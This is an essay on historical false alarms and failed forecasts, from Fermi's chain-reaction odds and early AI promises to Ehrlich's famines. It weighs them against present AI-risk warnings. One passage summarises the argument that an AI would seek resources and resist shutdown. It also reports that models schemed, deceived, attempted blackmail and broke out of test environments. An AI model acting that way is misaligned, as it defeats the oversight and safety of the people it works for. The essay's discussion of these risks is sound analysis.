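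Nobody had yet observed whether fission released any neutrons, let alone enough to keep a reaction going. Fermi was guessing at a quantity he would soon measure. By March, when there was evidence that fission released neutrons, Szilard and Edward Teller had persuaded Fermi to delay publication.

The chain reaction counts against Fermi's 10% estimate, but a single result cannot show that the estimate was bad given what he knew. The same is true of Bertrand Russell's odds on nuclear war.

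Rabi did not dispute the one-in-ten estimate, but he objected to Fermi's proposal to carry on as usual. Szilard later said that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Szilard was right about the stakes. The publication ban collapsed because a French team published anyway, and its April paper led German physicists to approach their government within days. Delaying a few papers would have been a small sacrifice to guard against a one-in-ten chance of that. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade is also just above 10%, which may be why the exchange appeals to people who share his worry.

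Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares retell the story in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They conclude that first intuitions are a poor guide to drastic change, even for a great expert in the field. They add that some possibilities are too remote to bother with, but a 10% chance is not.

The supplement runs 1933 and 1939 together. Szilard has his idea at the crossing and takes it to Rabi, who takes it to Fermi, with no mention of fission or of the five years in between. It even has Fermi willing to let the idea reach Germany and "its new chancellor, Adolf Hitler", though by February 1939 Hitler had been in office for six years. The omission matters because the supplement goes on to ask what physical argument Fermi could have had. Readers who don't know that the neutrons from fission were still unmeasured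 can't see why he was doubtful, so he seems to be merely scoffing.

They also write that Fermi stayed a sceptic almost until the Chicago reactor ran. That is hard to reconcile with their own account of the reactor, in which he predicted its behaviour in detail. He and his team had built dozens of experimental piles before it.

Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that people who defend Fermi invent reasons for him, such as that the Earth would already have exploded if such reactions were possible. They reply that Fermi was wrong, and that people can always find equally plausible arguments against things that are true.

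Whether or not that reason was Fermi's, other physicists had used it before the defenders did. Rutherford gave it in the letter to his friend. Frisch used it in 1939, when a colleague in Copenhagen suggested a chain reaction and he concluded from the existence of uranium deposits that there were too few neutrons. The footnote is right that the argument is weak, since engineers can purify and arrange uranium in ways that nature does not. But it treats the result as proof that the doubt was unreasonable. Fermi had allowed a one-in-ten chance that he was wrong, and people can only judge whether that was sensible from what he knew in February 1939.

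### Setting fire to the air

Nuclear physics also produced fears that did not come true. In 1903 Soddy called the Earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that was perhaps waiting for a detonator, and Rutherford playfully suggested that the right detonator might turn the planet into helium. Francis Aston, whose measurements of atomic weights helped to show how much energy nuclei contain, told the British Association in 1922 that all the water on Earth might conceivably explode at once, though he thought the chance too small to consider seriously.

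Aston also made fun of a newspaper article that called for suppressing such research. He imagined "elderly and apelike" ancestors grumbling about cooked food and the dangers of fire. He was right about the oceans, but he answered a warning about atomic energy with a prehistoric false alarm he had made up, 23 years before the atomic bombing of Hiroshima.

During the war, the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, considered whether an atomic explosion could heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. Fusion would release energy, which would heat the surrounding air and cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Heat would carry this chain reaction instead of neutrons, and it could spread only if the fusing nitrogen produced energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation. The physicists estimated both rates before the first test in July 1945 and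 concluded that the reaction would not spread. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a 1946 report, finding that, at any temperature, the air would lose energy faster than fusion produced it.

Physicists had raised the possibility that the air would burn, but hardly anyone had predicted that it would. Because the physicists could say how the fire would start, they could work out that it would not. A stated mechanism therefore gives people a way to check a warning, though it does not make the warning true.

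Such a check is only as reliable as the physics it uses. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo exploded with three times the expected force because the designers had treated one form of lithium in the fuel as inert. Any calculation of whether something could end the world needs a safety margin wide enough to cover a mistake like that.

### What today's warnings can point to

Szilard could name the exact observation that would prove him right, a reaction that released more than one neutron for each neutron absorbed. Nobody observed this for five years, and then several laboratories did within weeks of each other.

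Warnings about AI do have a mechanism in the sense of a causal story, and Chivers gives a short version. An AI pursues the goal its makers wrote down, which may differ from what they wanted. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach after being switched off, so the AI tries to gain resources and stay on. If it is much more capable than people, they cannot stop it. There is evidence for some of these steps. Chivers mentions models that schemed, deceived and attempted blackmail in tests, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had broken out of test environments. But he also reports that language models do not seem to be the relentless goal-seekers that people pictured a decade ago.

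AI has nothing like *k*, a quantity that researchers can measure, with a known value at which the danger begins. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this in *If Anyone Builds It*, where they write that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood his reactor. They take this as a reason to stop. In a dialogue, they imagine people stacking uranium bricks without understanding them. One character says there is no need to worry while scientists cannot agree on where the dangerous threshold is, and the other replies that the disagreement is a reason to worry more.

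The reply works for the bricks because the characters can already feel them warming each other, so they know the process reinforces itself. With AI, one of the disputes is whether there is a threshold at all. People warning about AI are roughly where Szilard was in 1934, when he could state a mechanism but had no measurement to support it. Ord adds a difference that favours AI, which is that the bomb was a weapon that governments developed during a total war.

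People who say that AI will stay harmless also need a mechanism. In *Don't Worry*, Anders Sandberg, who studies catastrophic risks, discusses a 1940 *Scientific American* article that reassured readers about uranium. French physicists had tried to start a chain reaction in a mass of uranium under water, and it had died out. They cautioned that this result might apply only to their experiment, but the article said most scientists thought it very likely applied in general. It stopped applying when other physicists changed the conditions, by slowing the neutrons with better materials or by using a different fuel.

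Sandberg compares this with the claim that AI is too unreliable to improve itself or do serious harm. He says an argument from what fails today needs some reason to think that nobody can change the conditions, or that the result will still hold if someone does. The limit must also be relevant to the danger. Even if AI systems never stop making things up, that would not make them safe, since people make things up too and are still dangerous.

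## Early promises of human-level AI and the AI winters

People who doubt today's AI forecasts can cite failed predictions from AI itself, as well as from aviation and physics. In the 1950s, the field's founders began to predict human-level AI, which could do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Sceptics argue that researchers have promised it ever since and been wrong each time, so people should discount what researchers promise now. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) makes this argument carefully, granting that old over-optimism does not prove new optimism unfounded. It suggests, however, that the people with the most expertise may be so excited by their field's advances that they understate its difficulties.

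This argument uses failed predictions better than most lists do, because it is based on comparing AI forecasts with other AI forecasts and includes a cause of failure that could easily still apply today. Its weak point is the claim that researchers have been wrong "each time", which suggests a long series of separate failures. Muehlhauser (2016), who was advising a foundation on risks from AI, read many early forecasts in their original context. He concluded that the hype peaked from 1956 to 1973, that people commonly exaggerate some of it, and that few experts after 1973 discussed human-level AI as likely to arrive soon.

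### What the founders predicted

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He and Allen Newell had prepared the talk together and published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs or of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs" (quoted in full by Gigerenzer and Goldstein).

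Their prediction about human-level AI was vaguer. Simon said that "in a visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds. Muehlhauser finds it unclear what Simon meant by this phrase, though the ten-year predictions around it suggest he meant a few decades. Simon had little evidence beyond a program that told the letter A from the letter O, one that found proofs in logic and one that played fair checkers, and he warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few".

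The mathematician Richard Bellman objected within months in a *Letter to the Editor* (1958), which offers would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." In their *Reply*, Simon and Newell took him to be calling their forecasts incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. Bellman was right that the forecasts would not come true within the ten years they allowed.

Simon made his most quoted forecast in a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations. He wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". AGIRecord, a website that collects failed AI forecasts, quotes the sentence on its own and dates it to 1965. In the same essay, Simon predicted that people would keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, meaning those at which their disadvantage against machines was smallest. His examples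 were jobs that require flexible handling of rough surroundings, some kinds of problem-solving, and face-to-face services. The economist Richard Langlois, in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002), judged that the essay's predictions had held up remarkably well.

Muehlhauser takes the context as a sign that Simon may not have meant human-level AI at all, which seems a little generous. People could keep a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines could do every job, just as a manager who types faster than her secretary should still leave him the typing if her advantage at managing is even greater. The context is therefore compatible with the literal reading of the famous sentence. Simon made a good forecast of who would do which jobs but was wrong about what machines would be able to do.

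The British statistician I. J. Good gave several dates for machine intelligence. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which is between 13 and 30 years, or roughly 1972 to 1989. His guess assumed that somebody would build one within the next hundred years, which he thought likelier than not, but people tend to omit this condition. In 1962 he gave a date of 1978 and a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he thought a machine far cleverer than any person was "more probable than not" before the end of the century. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was 24 years away, compared with 20 years in his 1959 estimate.

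Good was more accurate about how such a machine would work. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) predicts that the machine would probably contain vast artificial neural networks and would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, as a child does. Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks, and developers use reinforcement to train them.

The most extreme forecast of the period is also the least reliably sourced. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quotes Marvin Minsky of MIT as saying that "in from three to eight years" a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being. Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and according to one history of the field he wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, one of the robot's makers, said that the journalist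 had described demonstrations that never took place and that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. The article also says that the robot could work on the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. It misspells the robot's name, Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald".

Minsky later said that he had agreed at the time with his colleague John McCarthy, who expected an intelligent system in four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could not trace that remark back further than 1977 for McCarthy or 1981 for Minsky, so hindsight may have shaped the recollection. But Minsky had written in his own 1967 book that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation." A critic who wants to show that Minsky was too optimistic can quote that book instead of the *Life* article. The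 same caution about quoting the article applies to people worried about AI, because it also has Minsky supposedly saying of future computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

### What other researchers expected

Simon, Good and Minsky were unusually willing to make predictions. Most early publications on AI contain no predictions about how fast the field would move, and Muehlhauser suggests that doubters had less reason to write their views down.

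A poll from 1972 gives a wider view. The Edinburgh researcher Donald Michie published it in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), after remarking that nobody had an objective basis for predicting the rate of progress. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near the field took part. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said it would take more than 50. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

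Only the first group fits the stereotype of the AI researcher who thinks success is close. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) points out that the median answer was fifty years, longer than in almost all the later surveys Grace knew of. The poll, with 63 usable answers, also covers far more people than the eleven other pre-1980 predictions she had for comparison. She concludes that AI researchers evidently did not just say "twenty years" every year.

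About 59% of the poll's respondents expected human-level AI within 50 years of 1972, which was too optimistic, since no AI could do the full range of human intellectual work by 2022. The poll was also imprecise, because respondents seem to have had only five dates to choose from, and someone who expected a wait of 35 years may have chosen 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie explained little about the method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Still, the answers varied widely, and the largest group expected to wait more than 50 years, which readers could not tell from the famous quotations alone.

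The optimists also met skepticism from outside the field. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, head of research at Bell Labs, that Pierce's picture of computing was "almost completely false". Pierce, who had begun his lecture by saying he was no expert on computers, answered that he was not at all converted. Minsky then offered to bet that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Pierce asked. "Will I live so long?" Muehlhauser thinks that with less than 15 hours of study he might have shared the enthusiasm himself, but that 40 hours would probably have brought him closer to Pierce's view.

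### The first winter

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and confidence in it fall after researchers fail to deliver what they promised. The first one came in stages. In 1966 a committee led by Pierce told the American government that nobody had produced machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. The government then stopped funding such work.

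Michie illustrates the difficulty of machine translation with a pair of sentences. City councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence", or "because they advocated revolution". Any adult sees at once that "they" means the councilmen in the first sentence and the women in the second. A translator into French has to see it too, because French uses different words for "they" when referring to a group of men and a group of women. Grammar doesn't show which group is meant, so the translator needs some knowledge of councils, demonstrations and revolutions, which the programs of the 1960s lacked.

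In Britain, the head of the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, asked Sir James Lighthill to assess the field. John McCarthy's review of the resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), describes Lighthill as a distinguished hydrodynamicist with a recent interest in biology. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) printed his survey with comments from four other scientists, including Michie. Lighthill mainly complained that programs that worked on small problems failed on larger ones because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast, a problem researchers called the combinatorial explosion.

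Michie discusses a puzzle of McCarthy's that shows the trouble. Two opposite corners are cut off an eight-by-eight chequerboard, leaving 62 squares, and the task is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the board exactly. A program that tries every arrangement has an enormous number to get through, and on an eighty-by-eighty board the search is hopeless. But the two missing corners are the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other. Since each domino must cover one square of each colour, the dominoes cannot cover a board of either size, and no search is needed to show this. Researchers in 1973 did not know how to make a program find that kind of shortcut for itself.

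After the Lighthill report, the British government ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. At about the same time DARPA, the American military's research agency, cut its funding for AI, partly because Congress now required it to fund work with a military use. Accounts differ on how severe the winter was. Nils Nilsson, who had helped lead the Shakey project, later called the decade from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". The computer designer Danny Hillis recalled "explosive growth" at MIT's laboratory in 1974, followed a few years later by a sense that the problems were getting harder.

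### The second winter

Funding returned in the early 1980s for a more modest kind of AI, the expert system, which applies rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. One expert system, R1, configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Japan announced a ten-year plan for intelligent computers in 1981, and the United States and Britain responded with programmes of their own. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions by 1988.

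The expert systems industry then shrank, partly because the systems were expensive to keep up to date and failed on cases their rules did not cover. Ordinary workstations also undercut the specialised computers on which many of them ran. Companies and governments cut their spending, and Japan's Fifth Generation project wound down in the early 1990s without producing the machines its planners had described.

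Muehlhauser thinks investors in this second boom were mostly paying for useful narrow programs and didn't much expect human-level AI. He calls the evidence mixed, since a 1982 article in *Fortune* opened by asking whether researchers were on the threshold of a machine with genuine intelligence. The rest of the article described how hard it was to get even simple programs to work, and warned of a "first-step fallacy", the belief that getting a simple program to work means you are already on the way to an intelligent machine. Muehlhauser also examined a collection of published forecasts and found only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolated from the growth of computer power.

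Some researchers also warned of the second collapse before it happened. The phrase "AI winter" dates from a 1984 panel, held near the height of the boom, at which senior scientists urged colleagues to remember the earlier disappointment. The moderator, Drew McDermott, said that expectations might be too high and could end in disaster. He was right, so lists of failed AI predictions leave out warnings like his.

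The record before 1990 therefore contains one big failure to deliver human-level AI on time and a later business failure involving a different product. The many statements behind the first failure came from a small number of people who knew one another and shared the same assumptions, so they are closer to one failure than to many independent ones. Muehlhauser worked mainly from published forecasts and general histories, and a search through old grant applications might turn up more promises. On the evidence he found, "wrong each time" is an exaggeration for the period before 1990. Forecasts made since then need a separate check.

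### Sceptics who were wrong

The best-known critic of early AI was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he compared AI to alchemy and observed that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Two years later he played Mac Hack, a chess program from MIT, and lost. His loss delighted AI researchers, and people still tell it as the story of a sceptic proved wrong by a machine.

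Dreyfus's claim is a weak example of a failed prediction because he was describing the chess programs of 1965, and his description was roughly accurate. The enthusiasts' forecast about Mac Hack was less accurate. *Life* said in 1970 that the program would probably "master the masters" in four or five years, but no computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until Deep Blue did in 1997.

Dreyfus argued more broadly that a strong human player notices the promising part of the board without working through the alternatives, and that the programs of his day had no equivalent ability. He was right about people, but if he meant that a machine would need the same ability to play as well, he was wrong, because Deep Blue won by examining some 200 million positions a second. He also made himself easy to refute by writing about what a "digital computer" could not do when other passages show he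 meant a computer programmed by the methods of the 1960s.

Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's opponents, but after reading Dreyfus's 1965 report he decided that its criticisms were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, and that the replies often misrepresented them. One reply, Seymour Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accuses Dreyfus of writing about areas where he has "neither sensitivity nor knowledge". Unfortunately, the chess game made it easier for the field to ignore Dreyfus, who had identified why its methods would stall.

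Other sceptics were less accurate. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that translation requires intuition, which computers cannot have. He relied on a theorem by Kurt Gödel about the limits of formal systems, but did not explain why the same limits do not prevent human brains from translating. Computers now translate well enough for millions of people to use them every day. Pierce's committee reached a similar practical conclusion about the translation programs of the time, but it was right because it said only that success was not in immediate prospect.

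The most damaging mistake may have concerned neural networks. In 1969 Minsky and Papert proved that simple versions of them could not perform certain tasks. The proofs were sound, but funding for research on neural networks of every kind then fell to almost nothing. Funders treated a theorem about one design as if it applied to the whole approach, much as Simon Newcomb had judged every possible aeroplane by the materials he could imagine. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had been more careful in 1961. He doubted that existing computers could do much pattern recognition, but he suggested that a different type of machine might, one in which no single component had an easily described function, as is broadly true of modern neural networks.

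### Late and false

AGIRecord lists the 1957 chess forecast as "incorrect" and notes in the same entry that a computer took the title in 1997. Both statements are true, but "incorrect" does not distinguish late forecasts from false ones. A forecast is *late* if the event happens after the deadline, and *false* if the event is impossible or never happens. It is *overdue* if the deadline has passed and neither is yet clear. All three count as failed predictions, but they support different conclusions about the future.

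Of Simon and Newell's four forecasts, the one about chess came true thirty years after its deadline, and the one about an important theorem came true by November 2026 at the latest. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. This statement about the limits of computation had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. The next day OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^2.25 arithmetic operations and no fewer, which Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so the answer was new as well as the proof. This fits Simon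 and Newell's wording that a computer would both discover a theorem and prove it.

Their forecast about music is harder to score because the answer depends on the critic. The forecast about psychology looks false, since most psychologists still do not write their theories as programs, though Simon continued to argue that such programs were theories in the full sense. In 2019 Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* counted one of the four forecasts as fulfilled, but seven years later that count is out of date.

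In an email exchange with Rapaport (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in the same position. This overstates their success, because he had said ten years, and anyone who had planned around that date would have wasted a great deal of money. He was also wrong about what the chess title would mean. Early researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would reveal the core of human thought, which was why they cared about the prediction that a computer would become champion. Deep Blue fulfilled that prediction but taught people little about thinking.

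The two forecasts that came true late suggest how much one might discount today's. The chess title took four times as long as Simon and Newell predicted, and the theorem took up to seven times as long. If a researcher now expects human-level AI in two years, those factors give eight to fourteen years. Two cases are far too few for a reliable factor, and they leave out forecasts that have not come true. Good estimated twenty years for an artificial brain, and more than three times that long has already passed. But even a heavy discount of this kind puts the date later without making the event unlikely. A critic who says that human-level AI will never arrive needs evidence that the early forecasts were false, not just late. The eventual success at chess also does not show that every overdue forecast will come true.

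Delay also matters to people deciding when to prepare. Michie asked his respondents about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. About half called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". In June 1972 Michie and nine others met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the threats such machines might pose to humanity. They said it was too early to speculate about the effects of their research, a claim that the historical study *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* calls disingenuous and attributes partly to fear for their funding. They turned out to have more than fifty years to prepare. In 1959 Good had worried that people would have only "a very short transition period" in which to adapt, because he thought a machine brain would be of little use until it was nearly good enough to design its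 own successors. The dates he gave for this have passed, but his reason for expecting a short transition did not depend on them.

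## Predictions of famine, war and collapse

Most early forecasts about AI were promises. People who doubt AI risk also cite old warnings of famine, war and environmental collapse, which are more like the warnings they want to answer. The usual example is the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who died on 13 March 2026, aged 93 (Stanford University, *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died*, 2026). People still argue about him. In December, Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objected to a scientific journal's tribute that called him a visionary.

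### Ehrlich's famines

Ehrlich (1968) opened *The Population Bomb* by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over and that in the 1970s hundreds of millions of people would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". His magazine article from the year before dated the starvation to 1970 to 1985, according to Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026). Later in the book he was less certain. He wrote that the current level of misery would last perhaps two more decades if the optimists were right, and that massive famines would come "certainly by the early 1980's" if the pessimists were right. He thought most of the evidence favoured the pessimists.

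All these dates have passed. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed a few million people in the 1970s, not hundreds of millions.

Ehrlich was especially gloomy about India. He wrote that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought the country would be self-sufficient in food by 1971, "if ever". He quoted another expert, Raymond Ewell, who thought India might be able to feed 200 million more people by 1990 or 2000 but not by 1980. India's population grew by nearly that many by 1980 without the kind of famine Ehrlich expected, largely because farmers planted new high-yielding wheat and rice. Ehrlich knew about these varieties and called them a hopeful sign whose potential nobody could yet evaluate. That was a fair description of the evidence in 1967, but it is hard to reconcile with the certainty of his opening lines.

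The book also contains three scenarios for the following fifteen years, which Ehrlich labelled "just possibilities, not predictions". In one, a nuclear war leaves cockroaches as the most intelligent survivors. In the mildest, up to half a billion people starve, and he challenged readers to invent a more optimistic one. Critics should not score these stories as forecasts, but Ehrlich also wrote that they described "the kinds of disasters that will occur", so his disclaimer covered only the details. His range of possibilities was too narrow, because events turned out much better than even the mildest scenario.

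### *The Limits to Growth*

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and three colleagues, was based on World3, a computer model of population, industry, food, natural resources and pollution in which each quantity affects the others. In the "standard run", people go on behaving as they had before. Industry uses up the easily obtained resources and has to spend more and more of its capital on extracting the rest. Industrial output and food supplies then fall during the twenty-first century, followed by population. When the researchers doubled the resources in the model, pollution caused the collapse instead. In other runs, people limited births and industrial growth early enough for population to level off.

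These runs were conditional. *The Limits to Growth* mainly concluded that if existing trends continued unchanged, the world would reach the limits to growth within a hundred years, by 2072. That forecast has not yet come true or failed.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) included a table showing how exponential growth in use shortens the time a reserve lasts. A reserve that would last *s* years at constant use lasts ln(1 + *rs*)/*r* years if use grows by a fraction *r* each year. Known oil reserves would have lasted 31 years at constant use, but only 20 if use grew by 3.9% a year. At that growth rate, five times as much oil would have lasted 50 years, only two and a half times as long. Critics often cite the 20-year figure as a prediction that oil would run out by 1992, but it was meant to illustrate the effect of exponential growth. The calculation did leave out the way higher prices lead people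 to use less oil and search for more.

In 2008 the Australian researcher Graham Turner compared the model's runs with thirty years of data and found that events had followed the standard run fairly closely. This is weak evidence for the collapse at the end of that run, because the collapse comes after the years he compared, and a world headed for collapse can look much like one that isn't while both are still growing.

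### The bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon thought that people respond to shortages by consuming less, recycling, and finding new supplies and substitutes, so raw materials do not become more expensive in the long run. He challenged Ehrlich to bet on it. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the two sides signed a contract in October 1980.

Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) explains the terms of the bet. Simon and Ehrlich chose $200 worth of each of five metals at September 1980 prices. If the basket cost more in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would pay. The $1,000 basket lost $576 of its value. Tin and tungsten had fallen by more than 60%. Nickel and chromium were only slightly cheaper, and both would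 have cost more than in 1980 if the bet had ended a year earlier.

Ehrlich sent the cheque but said that the bet "doesn't mean anything". Donella Meadows quoted him comparing Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that things are fine so far. Ehrlich had picked the metals himself, so he had little basis for objecting to the test. His comparison also assumes that a collapse is coming, which is what he and Simon disagreed about.

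In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) tested the same bet from every starting year since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would usually have won. The 1980s were among the fifteen worst decades for him in their data. *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022) summarises work by Ross Emmett and Jesse Grabowski, who simulated the bet many times and got a similar result. They also found that Ehrlich would have struggled in the 1980s whatever basket he had chosen, so Simon was lucky mainly because of the decade.

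Human Progress' *Luck or Insight* supports Simon. It divides the price of each metal by a blue-collar worker's hourly pay, and on this measure Simon wins slightly more than half of the bets. It then removes every year in which the United States was at war, because the original contract cancelled the bet if the country was at war on the settlement date.

| Rerun of the bet | How prices are measured | Ehrlich wins | Simon wins |
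|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues, 98 ten-year periods | Corrected for inflation | 61.2% | 38.8% |
| Kiel and colleagues, 83 twenty-five-year periods | Corrected for inflation | 59.0% | 41.0% |
| Emmett and Grabowski, simulated repeats | Simulated from past prices | 63% | 37% |
| Human Progress, ten-year periods | In hours of work | 45.8% | 54.2% |
| Human Progress, war years removed | In hours of work | 30.1% | 69.9% |

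Correcting metal prices for inflation shows whether metals became more expensive relative to other goods, while measuring them in hours of work shows whether people could afford more metal. Excluding the war years is harder to defend because it removes a third of the bets, and the jump in Simon's score shows that Ehrlich would have won most of the excluded ones.

These percentages are all less reliable than they look because the ten-year periods overlap. The periods from 1900 to 1910 and from 1901 to 1911, for example, share nine years, so the 98 periods contain only about ten separate decades. Someone could easily get six wins out of ten by tossing a coin. The reruns therefore do not show that Ehrlich was right about scarcity, but they do show that a ten-year bet on five metals was a poor way to find out.

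The long-run figures are better evidence, and they support Simon. Our World in Data finds that the inflation-adjusted prices of these metals have changed little since 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. The starting date can still matter. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* reports that copper was more expensive in 2024 than in 1980 but cheaper than in 1900.

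People who cite Paul Ehrlich's bet with Julian Simon as proof that warnings of disaster fail are relying on a single result about metal prices. Ehrlich's famine predictions are a stronger example for them, because he gave dates and a death toll and was wrong about both.

### Civilization-ending war

In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilization, and that air power would do more than any other force to cause this. Clement Attlee, a future prime minister, said in the same debate that this would happen unless governments restrained air warfare. Mueller quotes Baldwin as an example of a failed alarmist but presents the remark as a response to chemical weapons.

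War began seven years later, and bombers burned London, Dresden and Tokyo. The war killed about 7% of Europe's population, according to *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 essay by Ben Landau-Taylor in Palladium. The Thirty Years' War killed roughly the same share in the seventeenth century. New weapons such as tanks and aircraft probably caused less than a tenth of the deaths. Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki took about a decade to grow past their pre-war populations. Baldwin was right to expect another war and the bombing of cities, but wrong to expect the end of civilization.

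Some of Mueller's other examples are plainer failures. Soon after the war, the diplomat Joseph Grew called a future war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world". In 1982, Jonathan Schell's bestseller *The Fate of the Earth* told readers that they would soon have to choose between extinction and getting rid of nuclear weapons. Like Ehrlich's scenarios, Schell's two options left out what actually happened, which is that governments have kept the weapons for 44 years without using them.

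### Why sceptics think AI is the next false alarm

Landau-Taylor gives the fullest version of this argument. He dates the popular fear that technology will destroy civilization to the end of the First World War, and thinks each new version of the fear develops in much the same way. Thinkers describe something that would be catastrophic if it went far enough, and they are usually right about that. Some of them then argue, on weaker grounds, that it will happen within a decade or two. Activists and journalists spread the story without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, although nobody has refuted the original argument.

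He thinks AI is following this path. He accepts that an AI far more capable than people could be dangerous, but he objects to the claim that it will arrive soon. He thinks that claim rests on models full of convenient assumptions and, ultimately, on a feeling that experts share.

Landau-Taylor says that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately from the general pattern. He also accepts that technology's power to destroy has grown. He concludes that people should demand a complete argument before they believe a prophecy of doom, and it is hard to disagree. But he offers no argument for his own claim that the technology of 2026 "does not seem especially close" to destroying civilization, so he is relying on a feeling too.

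Mueller puts more weight on the people who worry. After the Cold War, he writes, alarm moved to Japan, then to China and to international terrorism, and when those threats subsided the alarmists "were left with AI". If he is right, a new alarm is little evidence of danger. This would be a serious objection if the same people had raised each alarm, but Mueller does not show that they did, and many of those now warning about AI develop it professionally.

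Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, is more concerned with method, particularly the extrapolated curves he sees in both *The Limits to Growth* and AI forecasts. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) recalls a forecast that shows how badly such curves can mislead. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to the previous two thousand years of world population. It gave about 6.9 billion people for the year 2000, when the real figure was 6.1 billion, and an infinite number for Friday 13 November 2026. The curve was roughly right for forty years, but it could not account for families deciding to have fewer children.

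Recht then makes a claim that weakens his own comparison. He says that scenarios such as "AI 2027" come from talking to engineers and executives and are "design documents, not forecasts", because they describe what companies with trillions of dollars are trying to build. No company was trying to cause the famines Ehrlich predicted. If Recht is right, people have more reason to expect the technology in these scenarios than they had to expect mass starvation in the 1970s, though they would still need a separate argument that it will kill anyone.

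### Nobody survives to cite a correct forecast

One reply to the sceptics is that a record of failed extinction forecasts would look the same however great the danger had been. Suppose that on each of a thousand planets, somebody warns of extinction once a century for ten centuries. If the real chance of extinction is 1% each time, about 904 planets survive. If it is 30%, about 28 do. In either case, historians on every surviving planet find ten warnings and ten failures, so they cannot tell from that count whether the risk was 1% or 30%.

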